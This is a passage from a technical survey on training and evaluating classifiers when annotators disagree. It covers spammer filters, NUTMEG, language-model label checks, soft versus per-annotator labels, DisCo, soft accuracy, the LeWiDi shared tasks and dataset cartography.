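| 3 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Since the groups agreed on 80% of items, giving the smaller group the larger group's labels would be right about 80% of the time. NUTMEG did worse than that when each item had five labels and the smaller group made up 10% of annotators. Five randomly chosen annotators include nobody from such a group 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and NUTMEG must then estimate the group's label from that group's labels on other items. Ivey and colleagues advise recruiting enough people from each group, instead of just buying more labels.

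The method also depends on choosing the right groups. If feelings about swearing have little to do with gender, dividing annotators by gender leaves the dissenters outnumbered in every group, and NUTMEG treats them much as MACE would. Ivey and colleagues tested this on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, dividing annotators by age, education, gender and race in turn. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's spread of answers better than models trained on majority, MACE or individual labels, except when annotators were divided by race. For offensiveness, they found no significant differences. They suggest that disagreement about offensiveness didn't follow demographic lines, and give the example of a compliment containing a swear word.

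Sometimes a group can be identified only by a combination of traits. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared how much raters of AI-generated images agreed with members of their own group and with outsiders. A score above 1 means more agreement inside the group. Generation Z raters as a whole scored 1.03, but Black Generation Z raters scored 1.38, a difference that dividing raters by age alone would have missed. However, finer divisions produce smaller groups, for which NUTMEG is least accurate.

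Developers could instead infer groups from how people label, which Ivey and colleagues mention but did not test. One risk is that several people who always answer "no" agree perfectly with one another, so they could form their own group and receive high competence scores.

### Letting a language model object

A language model can be used to check a label without any information about the annotator, because it has already learned which labels tend to fit a text. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompt a model with labelled examples, including the text in question with its existing label, and then ask it to label that same text. The model could copy the label from the prompt. If it gives a different one, the researchers flag the original label and treat the model's answer as a possible correction. The idea is that a model will give a different label only if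 it assigns the one in the prompt a very low probability.

They want to flag only unreasonable labels. They define a label as reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept some line of reasoning that leads to it. By this standard, a good filter should accept most dissenting labels.

Some results are encouraging. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, the stronger models kept most existing labels and rejected most random ones. On two other datasets, models accepted different annotators' labels at similar rates, even when the annotators often disagreed. The models also rejected aggregated labels more often than individual ones, whereas we would expect a filter that enforces the majority view to do the opposite.

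However, a model could accept every annotator's labels at the same rate and still reject dissent. If each annotator holds an unusual opinion about 5% of texts, the model could reject exactly those labels. Rejecting random labels is also easier than telling a mistake from an unusual but sincere judgement. A more revealing test used posts with slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. The models were worse at accepting labels that assumed the writer was LGBTQ+ than labels that assumed the writer was not. Chochlakis and colleagues acknowledge possible bias and urge great caution in sensitive settings.

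Their human evaluation also relied on a narrow group of judges, six male student researchers aged 20 to 28. GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with the judges significantly more often than chance about which labels were reasonable, but GPT-3.5 and one version of Llama 3 did not. Training on the corrected datasets barely raised F1, from 0.652 to 0.653 on one and from 0.689 to 0.692 on the other.

*Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (Jinadu and Ding, 2023) uses a smaller model that learns to predict each annotator's labels. When the model gives a label a low probability, training replaces part of that label with the model's prediction. Suppose an annotator answered "not offensive", the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.9, and the method gives the prediction 60% of the weight. The new target is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in favour of "offensive", which reverses the annotator's answer. Jinadu and Ding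 found that low-probability labels were associated with minority opinions, so a low probability alone is not evidence of a mistake. They added a setting for the strength of the correction, and higher values push more dissenting labels towards the majority.

Comparing models' flags with the labels that annotators themselves withdrew shows more directly whether the models flag errors or opinions. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, 15 of every 100 labels were errors in this sense. GPT-4, which was given the annotators' explanations, found 46 errors among the 100 labels it ranked most doubtful. Ranking labels by the other annotators' approval found 47. In Zuo and colleagues' test, smaller models judged explanations that models had written, and the best of 12 configurations found 31. These methods clearly detect some errors, and newer models may detect more. But even in the best of these rankings,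 more than half of the flagged labels still had an annotator who stood by them.

Chochlakis and colleagues suggest showing an annotator the text again when a model flags their label, instead of always accepting the model's correction. The annotator then decides whether the label was a mistake.

### What to collect in advance

Each method depends on information that is hard or impossible to recover after annotation ends.

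| Method | What to collect | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Items with undisputed answers, and the time spent on each item | Spam between the checks |
| Repeats | Second answers to some items after a delay | Someone who always gives the same answer |
| VariErr's self-review | A reason for every label, and a second session with the same people | A misunderstanding the annotator still holds |
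| NUTMEG | Traits that divide opinion on the task, and enough people in each group | Dissent within a group |
| Language-model flags | Individual labels, and a way to contact annotators again | Errors that look plausible to the model |

Repeats and attention checks work best together. Repeats catch many random clickers, who often contradict their earlier answers, but they miss someone who always answers "no". A few checks whose only defensible answer is "yes" will catch that person, while a careful dissenter should pass both tests. If the answer to a check is open to dispute, as it is with friendly swearing, the filter will again remove people for their opinions.

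Reasons take the most time to collect. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, a combined total of roughly 20 minutes per sentence pair. A developer could limit the second round to labels that a model has flagged, but this would miss errors that the model rates as plausible.

Developers should also keep the labels they filter out, along with the reason for each removal. Fleisig and colleagues had to reject several datasets that had originally included known spammers, whose answers were no longer available. Without those answers, nobody can check whether the people removed were spammers or dissenters.

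## Ways to train a model on disagreeing labels

A developer who has several labels per item can train a model to predict one label for each item, the distribution of labels across annotators, or the label each annotator would choose. The usual losses for one item are as follows, where p(c) and q(c) are again the human share and the model's probability for label c, and yⱼ is annotator j's label:

| What the model predicts | Loss |
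|---|---|
| The majority label m | −log q(m) |
| The distribution, learned from a soft label | −Σ p(c) log q(c), summed over labels |
| The distribution, learned from individual labels | −Σ log q(yⱼ), summed over annotators |
| Each annotator's label | −Σ log qⱼ(yⱼ), summed over annotators, where qⱼ is the prediction for annotator j |

### Soft and individual labels have the same minimum

The two distribution losses look different, but the same prediction minimizes both. If n(c) of the n annotators chose label c, then log q(c) appears n(c) times in the sum over annotators. Since n(c) = n × p(c),

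−Σⱼ log q(yⱼ) = −Σ n(c) log q(c) = n × [−Σ p(c) log q(c)]

The loss on individual labels is n times the loss on the soft label, so the same prediction minimizes both. For a 3–2 split, the derivative of the soft-label loss is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6.

Three of five annotators called the Black Lives Matter tweet offensive. If the model predicts "offensive" with probability 0.6, the loss is 0.51 on each of their labels and 0.92 on each of the other two, an average of 0.67. At probability 0.99, the loss is only 0.01 on each of the three matching labels but 4.61 on each of the other two, and the average rises to about 1.85. Training on the majority label leaves out the two dissenting labels, so the loss always falls as the model becomes more confident that the tweet is offensive.

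In practice, a model has to give similar predictions for tweets it cannot distinguish, which keeps it from becoming certain about all of them. Majority voting still exaggerates the majority's share of opinion, even when the model does not memorize individual tweets. Suppose 60% of people would find each tweet in a large set offensive. Panels of five would label about 68% of these tweets offensive by majority vote, and panels of 25 would label about 85% offensive. A model that cannot distinguish the tweets would learn to predict a probability of 0.68 or 0.85 from the majority labels, but 0.6 from the individual labels, whatever the panel size.

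The equivalence holds for each item separately, but across a dataset, training on individual labels gives a tweet with ten labels twice the weight of a tweet with five, unless the developer divides each tweet's loss by its number of labels.

A developer who needs a single decision can train a model on both the single label and the soft label. *Beyond Black & White* (2021) describes a model that predicts the single label as its main task and the soft label as an auxiliary one. The auxiliary task reduced the penalty for errors on ambiguous items and improved performance across several language tasks.

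### One output layer per annotator

Even a perfect prediction of the label distribution leaves out who disagrees. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of tweets about Brexit in which three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled every tweet for hate speech. Whenever the two groups split completely, giving a soft label of 0.5, the Muslim annotators were the ones who called the tweet hateful.

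Annotator-aware models can learn how each annotator labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* uses BERT, an early pretrained language model, to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers. A separate output layer for each annotator then predicts that person's label from those numbers. Each text has labels from only a few annotators, so the loss sums the errors of only those annotators' layers. The shared part of the model learns from all the labels, and each output layer learns from one person's. For a new text, the model predicts every annotator's label and can then combine the predictions by vote.

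The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. They measured F1, which balances missed hate speech against false alarms, treating the majority label as correct.

| Model | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
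| A shared model with a separate output layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The separate models probably did worst because each was trained only on the posts one annotator had labeled. The shared model's advantage over the majority-trained model is harder to interpret. The majority-trained model found 69% of the hateful posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were hateful. Both figures were about 60% for the shared model. With a stricter threshold for flagging posts, the majority-trained model might have closed some of the gap.

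The variance among the shared model's 18 predictions for a post also tracked real disagreement among annotators better than the majority-trained model's confidence did. But a simpler model, trained only to predict how much annotators would disagree, did about as well as the shared model.

A separate layer for each annotator needs many labels from that person. On GoEmotions, which has 82 annotators, the shared model beat training on majority labels for only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels each, and six of those supplied fewer than 100. Only 1.6% of labels were positive for fear, so a hundred labels would contain one or two positive examples. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the shared model won on four emotions by less than one point each and lost on the other two by one to two points.

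### Annotators as vectors

A dataset with hundreds of occasional annotators needs a more efficient method, such as annotator embeddings. An annotator embedding is a short list of numbers that represents one annotator and is trained along with the rest of the model. A single output layer takes both the text and the embedding as input. Xu and Jurgens explain that this method scales to thousands of annotators who have each labelled little, because the annotators share almost all of the model except their embeddings.

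The Black Lives Matter tweet comes from a dataset with more than 800 annotators and about 54,000 labels, an average of fewer than 70 per annotator. An output layer for two labels on top of BERT has 1,538 parameters, far too many to learn reliably from 70 labels, while an annotator embedding might have 16.

If an annotator's embedding only raises or lowers the score for "offensive" by the same amount for every text, the model can represent a strict or lenient annotator, but not one who objects to friendly swearing and tolerates political insults. To represent that person, the effect of the embedding must depend on the text, which probably takes more labels to learn than general strictness.

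Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *Disagreement Matters*, combine embeddings with distribution learning in a model called DisCo, short for "Distribution from Context". It takes an item and an annotator as input, turns each into a vector, joins the vectors and passes them through further layers. It then makes three predictions:

- the label this annotator gives this item
- the distribution of all annotators' labels for this item
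- the distribution of this annotator's labels across all items.

Suppose one of the two dissenters on the Black Lives Matter tweet calls 20% of all comments offensive. For this annotator and tweet, the three targets are the label "not offensive", the tweet's split of 60% offensive and 40% not, and the annotator's split of 20% offensive and 80% not. The loss adds an error term for each prediction. The second and third targets are meant to help when labels are sparse, because they supply information about the item and the annotator that a single label lacks.

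For a new item, DisCo predicts how each annotator in the training data would label it and averages the predictions. If the predicted probabilities of "offensive" for five annotators are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the estimated distribution is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". To produce a single label, DisCo takes each annotator's most likely answer and returns the most common one, which here is "offensive".

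This average counts everyone equally, including people who clicked without reading. Weerasooriya and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't account for unreliable annotators, though some almost certainly are. A spammer who always answers "no" is easy to predict, so leaving spammers in the test data can make an annotator-aware model look better than it is.

### Someone the model has never seen

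A model that predicts each training annotator's labels is of limited use to a company whose users are different people. How well it can predict a new person's labels depends on how it represents annotators.

| Model | What training needs | Prediction for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | One aggregated label per item | The same answer as for everyone |
| Soft or individual labels without identities | Several labels per item | The estimated distribution |
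| Separate output layers | Identifiers and many labels per annotator | None, until the developer trains a new layer on that person's labels |
| Annotator embeddings | Identifiers and at least some labels per annotator | None, until the developer estimates an embedding for that person |
| DisCo | Identifiers, several labels per item and many labels per annotator | The average over known annotators |

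DisCo's vectors also depend on how much each person has labelled. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024), which examines DisCo on items that are hard for single-label models to learn, reports that DisCo performs poorly when annotators supplied few labels.

A model that describes annotators by their background could predict labels for people who have not labelled anything. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) propose one that learns how much weight to give each demographic trait. However, Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic traits added nothing to predictions based on a person's earlier labels, so predictions for new people may be little more than group averages.

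Grouping annotators by their answers is a compromise between modelling each annotator separately and ignoring who gave each label. *Beyond Majority Voting* clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per cluster. This performed better than both majority labels and individual annotator models, and took less compute to train than the individual models. A new annotator would need to label only enough items to show which cluster fits best.

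### Scoring a predicted distribution

Accuracy against the majority label does not distinguish overconfident models from better ones, and it also penalizes good predictions. If 60% of people find a tweet offensive, a panel of five will have a "not offensive" majority 32% of the time, and a model that predicts the true share will then count as wrong. In the 2023 competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organized, leading systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time on items with 40–60% agreement. No model could do better than 50% on items where the population is evenly divided, so this error rate is less poor than it sounds.

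Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose soft accuracy, which measures how much of the human distribution a prediction covers. For each label, take the smaller of the human share and the predicted probability, then add up:

soft accuracy = Σ min(p(c), q(c))

For the 3–2 tweet, a prediction of 0.99 scores min(0.6, 0.99) + min(0.4, 0.01) = 0.61. The table compares this measure with cross-entropy and with a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. Higher values are better for every measure except cross-entropy.

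| Probability of "offensive" | Matches the majority | Soft accuracy | Jensen–Shannon score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.85 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy can never exceed the Jensen–Shannon score, and they warn that the Jensen–Shannon score can be close to its maximum even when the prediction is wrong. In the last row, for example, a model that predicts the wrong majority label still scores 0.93. All three distributional measures rank this model above the overconfident one, which makes sense for estimating public opinion but not for a moderation system that must follow the majority.

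A different drawback of cross-entropy is that its lowest possible value is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The entropy is 0.67 for a 3–2 split, 0.50 for 4–1 and zero for a unanimous item, so even an ideal model scores worse on a contested dataset. Cross-entropy can therefore be used to compare two models on the same dataset, but not one model's results on different datasets.

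### What three to five people can show

A soft label is only an estimate of what a wider population would say. Suppose 60% of the people who could have labelled a tweet would call it offensive. Panels of different sizes would then give the following results on average:

| Panel size | Chance that everyone agrees | Average error in the "offensive" share | Average entropy (true value 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
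| 3 | 28% | 23 percentage points | 0.46 |
| 5 | 9% | 17 percentage points | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 12 percentage points | 0.62 |
| 100 | Almost zero | 4 percentage points | 0.67 |

More than a quarter of three-person panels would make this contested tweet look uncontroversial. Entropy estimated from a small panel is too low on average. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) approximates the shortfall as (K − 1) / (2n) in the natural-logarithm units used here, where K is the number of labels actually in use and n is the number of annotators. For two labels and five people, the shortfall is about 0.10.

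Small panels of annotators miss more of the disagreement when there are more labels to choose from. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) uses a dataset in which annotators choose how two pieces of text relate. At the finest level of detail, they chose an average of 6.3 different labels per item, but a panel of three could reveal at most three.

The uncertainty can change how good a model appears. GoEmotions has about 3.4 annotators per post. Inoshita grouped its emotions into seven classes and estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could reach when judged against a randomly chosen annotator. The estimate ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, so the same classifier could appear to have plenty of room for improvement or almost none. Inoshita's most cautious conclusion was that at least a third of a representative classifier's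 errors were unavoidable.

Small panels are less of a problem for training than for item-by-item scoring, because errors in individual soft labels tend to cancel out across similar items. Cross-entropy has the same advantage because it is a weighted sum of the shares of annotators who chose each label. The prediction that matches the population therefore still scores best on average, even with only three labels per item.

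Soft accuracy lacks this property. If 90% of people would call a comment offensive, a panel of five annotators will be unanimous 59% of the time. Averaged over all possible panels, a prediction of 0.9 has a soft accuracy of 0.88, while a prediction of 1.0 scores 0.90. With small panels, the measure can therefore reward the overconfidence that training on soft labels is supposed to prevent.

The number of annotators needed depends on what the developer wants to know. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on subsets of a dataset with 100 labels for every sentence pair. With about ten labels per item, the models achieved 87–95% of the possible improvement in matching the distribution of human labels. Learning which items divide people took 20 to 50 labels per item.

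A soft label also does not show how reliable it is, since 3–2 and 300–200 splits both become 0.6. If all shares are equally likely beforehand, a 3–2 split is compatible with a true share from about 22% to 88%, and a 300–200 split with one from about 56% to 64%. A label could preserve this difference by being a distribution over possible shares. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) consider this the least studied type of label.

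### Fourteen methods compared

Kurniawan and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of training methods, testing 14 methods on six datasets. The tasks included detecting hate speech and offensive tweets, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying the area of law that a request for help involves. They used small language models with roughly 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, also an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They trained every model three times and counted each combination of dataset, model and evaluation measure as one setting.

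Two of the simplest methods, training on individual labels and training on soft labels, did best overall. Each beat majority training in 68 of 78 settings, and at least one was among the top methods in about 90% of settings. They also matched or beat models trained directly on the evaluation measure in 23 of 26 cases. Of the 20 settings in which one of them failed to beat majority training, 15 used a measure that treats the majority label as correct.

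More elaborate methods can fail because of how their losses are defined. One method computes the loss for each annotator's label and keeps only the smallest, so the model trains only on the label it already favours. If annotators split 3–2 on whether an item is offensive and the model leans slightly towards "offensive", it ignores the other labels and becomes highly confident in "offensive", whether or not that was the majority label. This method did consistently worse than training on the majority label on the Arabic misogyny data and on sentence inference. Another method counts each label once if any annotator chose it, regardless of how many did, so 3–2 and 4–1 splits both become 50–50.

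Although individual and soft labels have the same minimum, Llama did better with individual labels on hate speech and on the inference dataset with 100 labels per item. Training the soft-label model for longer did not eliminate the difference. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from training on one label at a time, which leaves them more freedom in how they arrive at the distribution. However, they did not tune the training settings for Llama as they did for the smaller models, so the default settings may have suited one method better. Individual labels also take more compute to train on, since 100 labels per item make the dataset 100 times larger.

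The researchers also asked 18 practising lawyers to compare pairs of predictions for the legal data. For the smaller model, the lawyers' preferences between methods correlated at 0.80 with soft micro F1, which extends soft accuracy to items with several labels, and at 0.79 with ordinary F1 against the majority label. For Llama, no measure had a statistically significant correlation with their preferences. The lawyers ranked soft-label training first for Llama but individual-label training eighth of 13, behind majority labels. This is only one dataset, but it shows that experts do not always prefer the predictions with the better distributional score.

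The study included methods that model each annotator separately, but it scored them only on the distribution obtained by combining their predictions. It therefore supports using simple methods to predict how a group will split, but doesn't show which method best predicts an individual's label. Weerasooriya and colleagues' results also suggest that predicting the split doesn't require modelling annotators. Across six datasets, DisCo, which models annotators, came closest to the human distribution on three, and a simpler distribution model that ignored annotators came closest on the other three.

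### The shared tasks

In a shared task, competing teams train systems on the same data and organizers score the systems on hidden labels. Researchers have run three shared tasks on learning with disagreements, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The first attracted few entries. The second had 30 teams and four datasets, including the one with the Black Lives Matter tweet. Its organizers ranked systems by cross-entropy.

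In 2023, the choice of method did not determine the ranking. Systems trained on soft labels were among both the best and some of the worst, and two teams that used a separate output for each annotator also got very different results. The seven best teams did not publish papers, so it is hard to know what set them apart.

On the offensive tweets, three teams tied for first with a cross-entropy of 0.472. If the test tweets split like the whole dataset, a model that reproduced every panel's exact split would score about 0.33. No model could do that, because the split depends partly on which five people saw the tweet. On tweets that divide the population 60–40, a model that knew the population's exact shares would average 0.67, while the panels' entropy averages 0.56. The winning systems may therefore have been closer to the best achievable score than the gap between 0.33 and 0.47 suggests.

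*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which asked teams to predict both the distribution of labels and each annotator's labels. Fifteen teams entered. The table shows the errors in predicting each annotator's labels. The baseline always predicts the most frequent label. For irony and inference, the error is based on the share of wrong labels. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which used rating scales, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

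| Task | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Baseline error | Best system | DisCo entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.324 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.331 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 | 0.437 |
| Inference | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.124 | Not entered |

The largest improvements came on data where four people had labelled every item. These annotators had also written explanations, which the leading systems used as input. An explanation can reveal the label it justifies, so the errors may be low partly because the systems inferred labels from the explanations rather than predicting the annotators' judgements.

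On the irony task, only the winning system significantly beat the baseline. The organizers suggest that the large number of annotators made the task difficult, but the sarcasm task had even more annotators, with fewer labels each. Its winner still cut the baseline error by about a third, possibly because sarcasm was rated on a six-point scale. A model can learn from a few ratings that someone tends to give high scores, but it can learn little about which replies that person finds ironic from a few yes-or-no answers.

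The DisCo entry did worse than the baseline on all three datasets it entered, both in predicting label distributions and in predicting individual labels, although the differences on the paraphrase dataset were not statistically significant. Its developers report in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) that adding annotators' background information and changing the losses substantially improved DisCo, but these changes were evidently not enough to make it competitive with the newer systems.

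The two top-ranked systems used large language models and put examples of an annotator's earlier labels in the prompt. In the winner's own tests, these examples produced large gains on every dataset, while demographic information made almost no difference. Demographic information, particularly nationality and ethnicity, was more useful to some smaller models.

All three leading systems predicted individual labels first and combined them into a distribution, but Kurniawan and colleagues found that modelling annotators brought no general advantage in predicting distributions. Their study is better evidence about the training method because it compared methods on the same underlying models, whereas the competing systems also differed in their language models, training data and use of explanations. A developer who needs only the distribution can therefore reasonably start with soft labels. Predicting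 a particular person's label requires information about that person, and their earlier labels are the best-supported source.

Prompting with earlier labels could in principle work for a new user after a handful of answers, without retraining. The 2025 competition did not test this, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

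## Whether hard-to-learn examples show bad data or a limited model

Models trained on aggregated labels tend to do worst on items that annotators disagree about. A developer could conclude from this that the labels are wrong and should be removed, or that the labels are fine and the model can't learn them. Several data-cleaning methods assume the labels are wrong. For example, Chochlakis and colleagues treat a label as doubtful when a language model fails to copy it from the prompt.

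### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, proposed a way to find hard items from a single training run. Training usually passes through the data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After each epoch, the method records the probability that the model gives to the item's label in the dataset. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation:

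confidence = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − confidence)²]

Here E is the number of epochs and pₑ is the probability after epoch e.

Suppose a tweet's aggregated label is "offensive", and over five epochs the model gives that label probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Confidence is 1.00 / 5 = 0.20. The squared deviations from 0.20 add up to 0.025, so variability is √(0.025 / 5), or about 0.07. With probabilities of 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.50, confidence would be 0.50 and variability 0.32.

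Plotting every item by these two numbers gives a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn items have high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn items, like the tweet with a confidence of 0.20, are low on both. Items with high variability are called ambiguous, but this means only that the model's predictions for them fluctuated during training. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, human agreement rose with confidence, and variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known. Items that annotators disagree on therefore tend to have low confidence, whether or not they fall in the "ambiguous" region.

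Researchers dispute whether low confidence combined with low variability means a label is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank commonsense questions. They flipped 1% of the labels and retrained the model, and its confidence in the flipped labels fell. A simple classifier that used only confidence then separated flipped labels from correct ones perfectly. On the original data, it flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande labels and about 15,000 of more than 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande items to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

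This shows that the method finds problems, but not that they are errors. "Mislabelled or ambiguous" puts mistakes and contested items in the same category. The flipped labels also came from the easy-to-learn region, where the right answer was clear, so the test provides little evidence about items on which people disagree.

Another result suggests that many hard-to-learn labels are correct. A model trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande answered 77.9% of validation questions correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on a random third. The model could hardly have done so well if most of its training examples had been mislabelled. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that a model can fail because of its own limits or because the item is ambiguous, and that an item may move to a different region when another model produces the map.

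### Contested texts and a model of each annotator

*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* challenges the inference for subjective tasks, arguing that contested texts are hard to learn because models trained on aggregated labels are poor at extracting useful information from them. The researchers trained two classifiers for five epochs on each of three datasets. One was a single-label model built on RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model, and the other was DisCo, which predicts each annotator's label. The single-label model has one confidence value per text, for the aggregated label, while DisCo has one for each annotator's label.

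| | Offensive tweets | Intent to offend | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 10,440 | 45,318 | 39,565 |
| Possible labels | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Annotators | 819 | 307 | 7,912 |
| Average labels per text | 5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Average labels per annotator | 64 | 479 | 17 |
| Correlation of agreement with confidence, single-label model | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of agreement with confidence, DisCo | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
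| Weighted F1, single-label model | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Weighted F1, DisCo | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Agreement here is the share of a text's annotators who chose the majority label. Both models were more confident on texts with higher agreement, even though the single-label model had no data on how the annotators had split. DisCo was also more confident in labels that matched the majority than in labels that didn't.

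That second pattern reversed on texts where the single-label model's confidence was below 0.5. On those texts, DisCo was more confident in the dissenting labels in all three datasets. One example is the tweet "START PUNCHING BACK !!!", which the majority labelled offensive. The single-label model's confidence in that label was below 0.5, while DisCo's confidence in a dissenter's "not offensive" label was above 0.9. The researchers conclude that DisCo can extract valuable information that aggregation throws away.

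DisCo's F1 was no better on the tweets and slightly worse on intent to offend. F1 was clearly better only on hate speech, where DisCo had the most trouble telling annotators apart. It learned more than one label with a confidence above 0.5 for only about 12% of the contested texts in that dataset. The researchers attribute this to having only about 17 labels per annotator.

### How much of the reversal was predictable

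The tweet with a confidence of 0.20 in "offensive" must have had an average probability of 0.80 for "not offensive", since there are only two labels. Suppose a second model, with no information about the annotators, gives about the same probabilities from the text alone. If three annotators chose "offensive" and two chose "not offensive", its confidence is 0.20 in each majority label and 0.80 in each dissenting label, so the reversal doesn't require information about who dissented. By selecting texts on which the single-label model had low confidence, the researchers selected texts whose wording already pointed to the minority label.

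Such texts can arise even if every annotator was careful and the model is as good as it could be. In the earlier example of tweets that 60% of people find offensive, a model trained on five-person majorities predicts "offensive" with a probability of about 0.68. When most of a panel votes the other way, the model's confidence in the aggregated label is therefore only 0.32. A more powerful model would not help, so the developer needs more annotators.

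The researchers also measured confidence on the same labels they had used for training. Training DisCo raises the probability of each dissenting label, whereas training the single-label model lowers it, so some increase in confidence was almost guaranteed. DisCo may also have memorized particular combinations of text and annotator. For a notable minority of contested texts in the two-label datasets, DisCo was confident in one label for some annotators and in the other label for others. This is the best evidence that it learned something about annotators. Selection cannot explain this result, because the text is the same each time, but memorization could.

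The correlations do not support the title's claim either. If aggregation were the main reason contested texts are hard, switching to DisCo should have weakened the correlation between agreement and confidence, but it was slightly higher in all three datasets. The comparison is rough because one correlation is calculated over texts and the other over individual labels. A model that predicted exactly how annotators split on each tweet, but not which annotator chose which label, would have an average confidence of 1.00 on unanimous tweets, 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on 4–1 splits and 0.52 on 3–2 splits. A model that also predicted each annotator's label perfectly would have a confidence of 1.00 on every tweet, and DisCo was evidently still far from that.

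Another problem with the hate speech results is that the aggregated label is not a majority vote. The dataset's creators used a statistical method called Rasch measurement to combine ratings on ten scales, such as insult and dehumanization, into one score. They then divided the scores into hate speech, neutral and supportive. DisCo instead learned each annotator's answer to a single question about hate speech. The two models therefore had different targets, which may explain some of the gap in F1. This may also explain some of the reversal, since even a unanimous panel can disagree with a Rasch label. In one of the study's examples, a homophobic post telling its target to burn in hell has "supportive" as its "majority label".

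That label is wrong on any reasonable reading, but the researchers extend the judgement to less clear cases. They suggest that the majority label is inaccurate when DisCo was confident in a dissenting label and the single-label model was not confident in the majority label, and that the dissenter was inaccurate in other examples, where DisCo had very low confidence in the dissenting label. This again uses a model's confidence to decide which label is correct, which is the inference they set out to challenge. "START PUNCHING BACK !!!" could be a call to violence or encouragement to stand up for oneself, and neither label is clearly a mistake.

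The study supports the narrower conclusion that a model's low confidence in an aggregated label is a poor reason to delete a text, because other labels for the same text may be easy to learn. The study does not show that limitations in the model caused the low confidence.

### Experiments that could decide

Four further experiments would show whether DisCo had learned annotators' views.

| Experiment | If DisCo learned annotators' views | If it did not |
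|---|---|---|
| Train a model on individual labels without identities, and examine the same hard texts | The reversal is much weaker than in DisCo | The reversal is about as strong |
| Hide some annotators' labels during training, then predict them | DisCo predicts hidden dissent better than the model without identities | It does no better |
| Randomly swap labels among the annotators of each text before training | DisCo's predictions of hidden labels get worse | They stay about the same |
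| Replace some labels with known errors | DisCo is less confident in the errors than in real dissent | It is equally confident in both |

*Same Target, Different Basins* used a more drastic version of the swap on images, giving each image the votes that people had cast on another image. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance for ten classes, so the overall amount of disagreement was useless to the model when the votes were not matched to their own images. Swapping labels among the annotators of one text would keep the labels matched to that text and remove only the information about who gave which label.

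Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether dataset cartography could find labels that annotators had later withdrawn as mistakes. They trained a small language model on all the labels for their 500 sentence pairs and ranked the labels by the model's confidence in them. Of the 100 labels with the lowest confidence, about 24 were mistakes, compared with 15 expected by chance. Roughly half were valid labels on pairs that had more than one valid label, so low confidence indicated disagreement more often than error. A model trained on more than 500 pairs might have done better.

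The model's confidence was more useful for finding errors when combined with the annotators' votes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them, which gave an average precision (a score for placing errors near the top of the list) of 40.8. Using the model's confidence to break ties, such as between two labels with one supporter each, raised this to 50.4.

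### Which effects belong to the data and which to the modeller

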